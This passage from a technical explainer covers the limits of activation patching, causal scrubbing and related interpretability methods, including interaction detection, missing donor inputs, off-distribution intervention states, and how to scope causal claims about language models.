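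| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B set to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A set to 1 and B set to 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Patching one output at a time can't distinguish the mechanisms, whatever values are used, because they give the same result whenever only one output changes. An experiment has to set both outputs at once to show the difference.

Kadu and colleagues measure how much single patches can miss by considering every hypothesis that is a polynomial of degree 3 or less. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients, for 1, *a*, *b*, *a*², *ab*, *b*², *a*³, *a*²*b*, *ab*² and *b*³. Along a straight line it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. Two lines supply seven independent constraints rather than eight, because they cross at the unpatched state and share one constraint there. That leaves three independent differences that no single patch can detect, namely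 the product above multiplied by 1, by *a* and by *b*.

With *k* sites there are *k* lines through the same point, which supply 1 + 3*k* constraints. For two and five sites, the undetectable dimensions number

$$\binom{5}{3} - 7 = 10 - 7 = 3, \qquad \binom{8}{3} - 16 = 56 - 16 = 40$$

These are 3/10 (30.0%) and 40/56 (71.4%). The percentages count independent ways cubic hypotheses can differ, but do not measure how likely a real model is to differ in those ways.

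The result also depends on the relationship between A and B being linear. If A affects B through a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, the simplest undetectable polynomial has degree 5. For the softmax and gated connections the team analysed, single patches can detect every polynomial difference.

### Weak evidence in trained models

In trained models, the recorded states scattered around the line. A layer's output is a long vector, so two inputs that give the same one-number summary *a* can still produce different values of *b*. Single patches could therefore distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses in principle, but sometimes only by a small margin. In the example above, if patching A to 1 gave *b* = 1.01, the two mechanisms would predict 2.01 and 2.02. A small measurement error could hide that difference, but the joint patch separates the two predictions by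 2.

Kadu and colleagues ran 185 experiments on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each on one pair of attention layers. They estimated the line from the single patches, computed the product term, and compared its mean square under joint and single patching. The mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching in 171 experiments. In 180 experiments, the advantage of joint patching was greater than for 95% of randomly chosen polynomial differences.

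A mean square ten times larger corresponds to a typical size about three times larger. This figure measures how visible such an interaction would be and doesn't establish that the model contains one. The researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the experiments share prompts and tasks. They also reduced each layer's output to a single number, which may discard the interaction that matters.

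A further test measures the interaction directly. Write *Y*(*a*, *b*) for the readout when the experimenter forces both outputs, and *b*₀ for B's output before any patch. The four-point contrast is

$$Y(a,b) - Y(a,b_0) - Y(a_0,b) + Y(a_0,b_0)$$

It is zero if B's effect is the same before and after the change to A. For the first mechanism in the table it is 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0, and for the second it is 6 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 3.

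The team applied this test to the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small, where A was a head that makes name movers attend less to the repeated name and B was a name mover. Across 31 combinations of head pair and prompt, changing A altered B's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, measured as a root mean square over the tested states. The largest change in a single state had a median of 17.4% across the combinations. For these heads, adding the two forced effects approximates their joint effect well.

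Single patches would not have established this. The researchers fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict the contrast. The model's median error was 7.45 logits, compared with an error of 0.010 from predicting zero.

A replication on 24 new prompts met both of its preregistered size limits in all eight sentence templates. But the limits were generous. One allowed a change of 1% of the name mover's full range, about 6.5% of its typical effect. The team also could not tell whether these heads interact more than heads with no known role in the task, because most control results were too close to numerical rounding error. Their preregistered rule required every criterion to pass, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

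The small interaction is compatible with the large ones that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. The earlier head is thought to act mainly by changing what the name mover attends to and writes, and Kadu and colleagues excluded this effect by fixing the name mover's output.

### What each remedy costs and reveals

The table below shows the compute required for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on one prompt, except for the last row, which reports published experiments on other models.

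| Method | Patched or ablated runs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore and corrupt each head | 288 | Simple "and" and "or" pairs | Majority votes and larger groups |
| Patch every pair of heads | 10,296 | Interactions between two heads | Interactions that take three or more |
| Remove a known group, then each other head | About 280 | Backups for that group | Backups for any other group |
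| Path patching | One for each proposed set of paths and pair of inputs | The route an effect takes | Redundant routes |
| Ablate random subsets and fit a regression (COAR) | 50,000 to 200,000 | Each component's average effect | Which components interact |

Searching for interacting components by joint patching takes many runs. Testing every group of three heads would take 487,344 runs, and testing every combination of four values at five sites, which is enough to settle every cubic hypothesis, would take 1,024. Testing a pair that the researcher already suspects takes far fewer, since the four-point test adds only two runs for each tested state. Meng and colleagues also patched jointly when they restored ten MLP outputs at once, but that test alone could not show whether the outputs contributed separately or depended on one another.

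Comparisons between joint and single patches also need to use the same range for both. In 105 of Kadu and colleagues' 185 experiments, joint patching initially seemed weaker in some direction. The single patches had pushed outputs beyond their values on the donor inputs, while the joint patches had not. Using the same range reduced the number to 9.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, avoids most of the search by starting from a known group of heads. It measures the effect of removing each other head, first with the group intact and then with it removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect increases. With the name movers as the known group, it ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Preventing the eight highest-ranked heads from responding to the damage lowered the logit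 difference by a further 0.90, so they did much of the repair. The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms, where the average rank correlation between the method's scores and measured repair was only 0.12.

Path patching changes what one component receives from another without changing what everything else receives. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any set of paths from input to output. In effect, each path gets its own copy of the input. The researchers feed the original prompt to the paths they hypothesize are important and a different prompt to the rest, then measure how much the output changes. This can show whether component A affects the answer directly or through component B, which ordinary patching cannot.

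Researchers tested the standard account of how a two-layer model continues repeated text. It explained 28.2% of the effect, and adding paths that the tests showed to be missing raised this to 73.5%. But even a perfect score would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If a majority vote of five identical components sets the output, any three determine it, so a hypothesis that omits the other two passes the test.

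In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) disabled random subsets of a model's components, recorded the output each time, and fitted a linear regression that gives every component a score. This method, COAR (component attribution via regression), needs no hypothesis about which components belong together. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, they disabled 5% at a time in 100,000 runs. The sum of the scores predicted the effect of new random ablations with an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from disabling one component at a time. Most of their tests used image models, but they also applied the method to GPT-2 and Phi-2.

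Because COAR varies the rest of the model, it can detect components that look unimportant on their own. If all four rows of the truth table are equally common, regression gives A and B a score of 0.5 each, whether either one is enough or both are needed. The scores therefore show that A and B matter but not how they combine.

The share of components disabled also affects the scores. If 5% are disabled, B is present in about 95% of runs, so A's score would be about 0.05 if either component is enough and 0.95 if both are needed. Disabling more components would make redundant ones easier to find, but it would also push the model's internal states further from those of an ordinary run.

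## Hypotheses that need inputs nobody has

With enough compute, an experimenter who suspects that several components work together can always patch another combination of them, but more compute doesn't help when the experiment needs a replacement state from an input that doesn't exist.

Causal scrubbing swaps states between inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, and in practice such inputs can be missing. To test whether an attention head responds only to certain names at certain places in a text, a researcher has to replace the head's output with its output on another text that has the same names in the same places. In an example from Redwood Research, the same first name has to appear at token positions 12, 45 and 317, and the same surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web text probably contains only one such sequence, which leaves no second text for the swap.

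The failure is easy to overlook because performance stays the same. If only the original text fits the description, a program that draws donors from the dataset will draw that text every time and replace each state with an identical copy. This part of the hypothesis then passes without being tested. Anyone who reports a scrubbing score should therefore also report the number of different donors.

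### How quickly donors run out

If a hypothesis names *k* independent properties, and property *i* holds for a share *p* of the *N* inputs in a dataset, the expected number of matching inputs is

$$N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

With ten billion inputs and properties that each hold for one input in 1,000, the matches disappear quickly:

| Properties a donor must have | Expected matches |
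|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.00001 |

For five properties, a researcher would need a dataset 100,000 times larger to expect a single match.

Properties of real texts are rarely independent. A text with "Astrid" at position 12 is much more likely than average to have "Lindgren" at position 13, so the full name has more matches than you would predict by multiplying the frequencies of the two names. But this also makes texts with only one of the names scarcer, and the researcher needs those texts to find out which name matters.

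Causal inference has a name for the requirement that fails here. Positivity means that every group *x* in the population has some chance of receiving each treatment *t*:

$$P(T = t \mid X = x) > 0$$

In a swap test, each combination of properties in the hypothesis has to occur in several inputs that differ in other ways. If a combination never occurs, the test can't check that part of the hypothesis, just as medical records can't show what a drug would do for patients with kidney failure if doctors never give it to them. More data can help when the sample happens to lack a combination, but not when the combination is impossible, such as an English sentence whose subject has no grammatical number.

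An experimenter can overwrite a model's hidden state with any numbers, which isn't possible with a patient, but it is hard to know which numbers a suitable input would have produced.

### Writing the missing donor

The simplest remedy is to write the input rather than search for it. Redwood Research notes that the problem goes away if researchers can produce suitable samples without drawing random texts and discarding the ones that don't fit.

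Templates can supply the needed inputs for many tasks. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the researchers ask the model whether an item's price falls between two amounts. They fill in all three numbers, so they can produce any combination immediately. The method assumes that the blanks control everything relevant and that the model treats a template like any other text. A finding from one template may not hold for another, since the same researchers found that rewording the sentences about John and Mary lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

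Invented people and places allow combinations that don't exist in the world, as with the invented names in PrISM. They work for tests of shortcuts and reasoning, but they can't provide donors for a test of factual recall, because the model has no facts about invented people to retrieve.

A language model can also write the counterfactual text, for instance by changing one property of an existing passage. This assumes that the model changes only that property, which is doubtful because researchers have found systematic bias in such rewrites. Checking the texts helps a great deal. If a model got each of five properties right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all five right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its texts, and a researcher could discard the rest and still have plenty. A short program can check which names are at which positions, but checking for sarcasm takes another model or a person,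 whose mistakes remain in the dataset.

Choosing donors by a label can also supply information that the model never had. Redwood Research describes a model that must guess one bit of a scrambled number, in an easy or a hard mode. A right guess scores 2 points and a wrong one −1 in easy mode, compared with 10 and −20 in hard mode. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model can't unscramble the number, so it guesses in easy mode, declines in hard mode, and averages 0.25 points overall.

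Suppose a researcher claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard input, the test then uses donors that share the correct answer. Half of them are easy inputs on which the model happens to guess that answer, so the scrubbed model is right half of the time and averages 5 points in hard mode. Its overall average rises to about 2.6 even though the hypothesis is false, because the researcher's choice of donors supplied the answers. The same could happen with donors that someone writes specifically for the test.

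### Accepting near matches

Causal scrubbing permits a swap only when the hypothesis assigns both inputs exactly the same value. This rule is awkward for continuous features, such as the length of a sentence or the strength of an emotion, because two inputs may never match exactly. Redwood Research also considers it inconsistent to demand perfect matches while accepting hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly.

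In Redwood's proposed extension, generalised causal scrubbing, a hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap. Inputs with nearly equal values would swap often, and inputs with very different values rarely or never. Because these probabilities can vary smoothly, a researcher could use gradient descent to search for a good hypothesis. Redwood had tried the idea only a little and reported unsolved conceptual problems, including how to combine two hypotheses into one.

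Near matches work only if the model's behaviour changes gradually with the feature, which it often doesn't do at a threshold. In the sentences about a war that began in 1732, moving the start by one year, to 1733, makes 33 an invalid ending.

Accepting partial matches is also of limited help. In the example with five properties, ten billion inputs would include, on average, about 0.05 with exactly four of the properties and about 100 with exactly three. Each of those 100 would lack two properties that matter under the hypothesis.

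A more detailed hypothesis sometimes lets each donor input match fewer properties. If five components each detect one property, the researcher can take each component's state from a different input, with about ten million inputs to choose from for each. The later layers then receive a combination of states that probably no single input would produce. Redwood Research gives a related reason for not drawing every unimportant state from a separate input. Its researchers think the inputs should keep some of their usual correlations, but they aren't sure which ones matter.

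### Swaps that should change the answer

A commenter on Redwood's post suggested also making swaps that should change the model's behaviour, and checking that they do. Donor texts for this test are easy to find, because almost every text lacks the six names in Redwood's example. Replacing the head's output with its output on one of these texts should remove whatever effect the names had.

This would catch some errors that ordinary scrubbing misses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that returns the first of two bits, and a false hypothesis that it returns the second. If that hypothesis were true, changing only the second bit would change the output, but it never does. Another program in the paper, which adds up a list of numbers, would still be a problem. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number, and changing any earlier number does change the total,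 as it would if the hypothesis were true.

Someone replied to the commenter that the idea might be good but that such swaps could take the model "importantly off distribution". The test might then reject a hypothesis that correctly describes the model on ordinary inputs. This objection is strongest when only one part of the state changes and the rest still represents the original text. It also applies to building the internal state by hand, the most direct remedy for a missing donor.

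### States that no input would produce

A researcher might build a state by taking the hidden state from a real text and adding a vector for each missing property. This assumes that the researcher has the right vectors, that their effects are additive, and that later layers process the result as they would a state from real text. A state that no ordinary input would produce is off-distribution, and the model was not trained to respond to it in any particular way.

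Even setting a component's output to its average can make an irrelevant component seem to matter. Redwood Research imagines a model that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when an experimenter fixes one irrelevant component at its average. On inputs where the model usually guesses too high, the change makes its predictions worse, so the component looks useful. On inputs where it usually guesses too low, the change improves its predictions, so the component looks harmful. Redwood prefers to use the component's output from a random input, which is at least an output the component really produces.

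Zhang and Nanda criticised the Gaussian noise in causal tracing on the same ground, after finding that it disrupted attention in a way that swapped prompts did not. A simple calculation shows how unusual the noisy embeddings are. Meng and colleagues used noise with about three times the spread of real embeddings, and the variances add, so the corrupted embeddings have about

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$$

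times the normal spread. A restored run then combines one clean state with states computed from that noise.

Swapping values between natural states doesn't guarantee a natural result either. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for patches that replace single coordinates. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius *r* around the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from the origin. With enough swaps, this must happen for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

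They also measured the effect for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and patching directions found by distributed alignment search. All three produced states that differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other. The methods' findings may still be correct, because the unnatural part may lie along directions that have no effect on the output.

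### A right answer through the wrong unit

The harmful case is the one that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated with learned directions, in which a patch gives the expected answer through a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show that simply adding an average difference can do the same. Its state *h* has four numbers, which feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
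$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector should turn a B state into an A state.

| State | *h* | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
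| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B case 1 plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B case 2 plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network classifies both altered states as A, but it does so for B case 1 only through the third unit, which is inactive for every natural state. Judged by output alone, the intervention appears to work perfectly, and a researcher might conclude that this unit helps the network recognise A.

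Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In this example, that gives the average in the last row and removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural pathway caused it. The confirmation is weaker than it sounds because a mixture of natural states can also be unnatural. Here, the network doesn't classify the average of its own two A states as an A.

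An altered state can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered state gives A when a context value is below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it is above. No natural state gives C while that value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would think the intervention was safe, and no one can test every context of a real model.

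As a partial remedy, the team adds a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps each patched state close to the average of real states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. However, computing that average requires real inputs with the intended combination of values, and those are the inputs missing here. A modified penalty handles each variable separately, so it needs inputs with each value but not with the combination. It reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 and transferred better to unfamiliar classes, but the team tested it only on small synthetic problems.

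### How common wrong pathways are

Such pathways appear to be rare in ordinary models, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The researchers planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they would know when an intervention used one, and ran 1,405,500 interventions. Interventions trained to succeed tended to use the planted pathways in models of every size.

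The researchers also developed a test that needs no labelled examples. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random positive case (here, a success through the wrong mechanism) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range.

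This is reassuring for most published patching results, though the test could still miss an unusual combination of individually normal units. The finding about optimised interventions also suggests treating learned directions with more caution than plain swaps.

Researchers can run less demanding checks themselves. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score another model's answers), measures how far a patched state is from the average natural state, relative to the natural spread in each direction. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged patch as harmful if it also has a large effect on the output. But under the library's distance formula, an ordinary state with 768 dimensions would typically be about √768, or 28, from the average, so without rescaling the check would flag almost everything. A large effect also isn't evidence of a wrong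 pathway, since patching the right one should have a large effect too.

In their study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the line break after the answer and used the next token as a control position. The same interventions moved the hidden state about equally far from its natural value at both positions, but only those at the line break had much effect on confidence. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it can't exclude an unnatural pathway that starts at the line break.

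### What a study can claim without the data

Researchers who can't get the inputs they need can still report a narrower finding. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify claims by three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. One of their examples is a model that refuses harmful requests:

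| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does a hidden state predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from that state |
| Intervention | Does changing the state change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse a prompt it answered? | The change would have worked for that prompt |

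Activation patching belongs to the level of intervention. It supports a claim about an edit's average effect on the prompts tested, but not the claim that the edited state is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompts.

Counterfactual claims are in some ways easier to test on a model than on a patient, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with an edit. It is harder to test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the researcher has to know which state represents recognising harm and what to hold fixed, and may have no suitable donor.

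In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half as saying more than the evidence supported. The team judged the strength of each claim partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

They also link what researchers can claim to the interactions available to them. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Researchers studying features that always change together can at least identify which missing inputs would distinguish the features.

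Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the tested population part of the claim itself. The researcher declares a distribution *D* of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions, scores each test between 0 and 1, and estimates the average score:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim D \times \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right]$$

Here *X* is an input, *I* an intervention and *Y* the score, such as the recovered share. The method gives a range for θ that remains valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, 102 tests were enough to establish that restoring a 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average, while a simpler statistical bound needed 1,875.

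The guarantee covers only the declared population, and the choice of population can greatly change the result. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed 68.9% of the time. Each figure measures fidelity for a different population, so neither is the simplified network's one true fidelity.

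Asiaee's method lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail and then reweight the results. The sampling must also satisfy positivity, meaning that every intervention in the declared population has some chance of selection. If an intervention needs a donor that doesn't exist, the researcher has to construct one or exclude the intervention from the claim. Rare cases that do exist can barely affect the average, so an explanation that failed on all of the rarest 0.01% of swaps could still score 99.99%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but doesn't show that the quantity captures the model's real mechanism.

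### Testing a mechanism on unfamiliar inputs

Whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs says anything about unfamiliar ones is partly an empirical question. Huang and colleagues approached it by trying to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find the part of the hidden state that carries a variable of the proposed algorithm, such as the position of the right name.
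2. Run the model on an unfamiliar input and save that part of its state.
3. Patch it into several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Measure how reliably the model gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. If it does so reliably, predict that its answer to the unfamiliar input is correct.

This avoids the missing-donor problem by using the unfamiliar input itself as the donor, so nobody needs a second input with the same properties.

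Huang and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, each with two changes that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. They compared it with the model's output probabilities and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for one change per task, using the best version of each method:

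| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before → after | Output probability | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| John and Mary, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
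| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs, where the probe or the output probabilities sometimes did better. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, not how it works out law or algebra, and the gain was correspondingly small.

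These results are evidence that a mechanism can extend beyond the inputs on which researchers found it, and that its absence often accompanies a wrong answer. Researchers still can't assume that the mechanism is present in a new input, since the method checks each one by patching. The changes were also fairly mild, and the researchers could write them themselves, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign.

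In swap tests on familiar inputs, some states in early layers had strong causal effects, but they predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.
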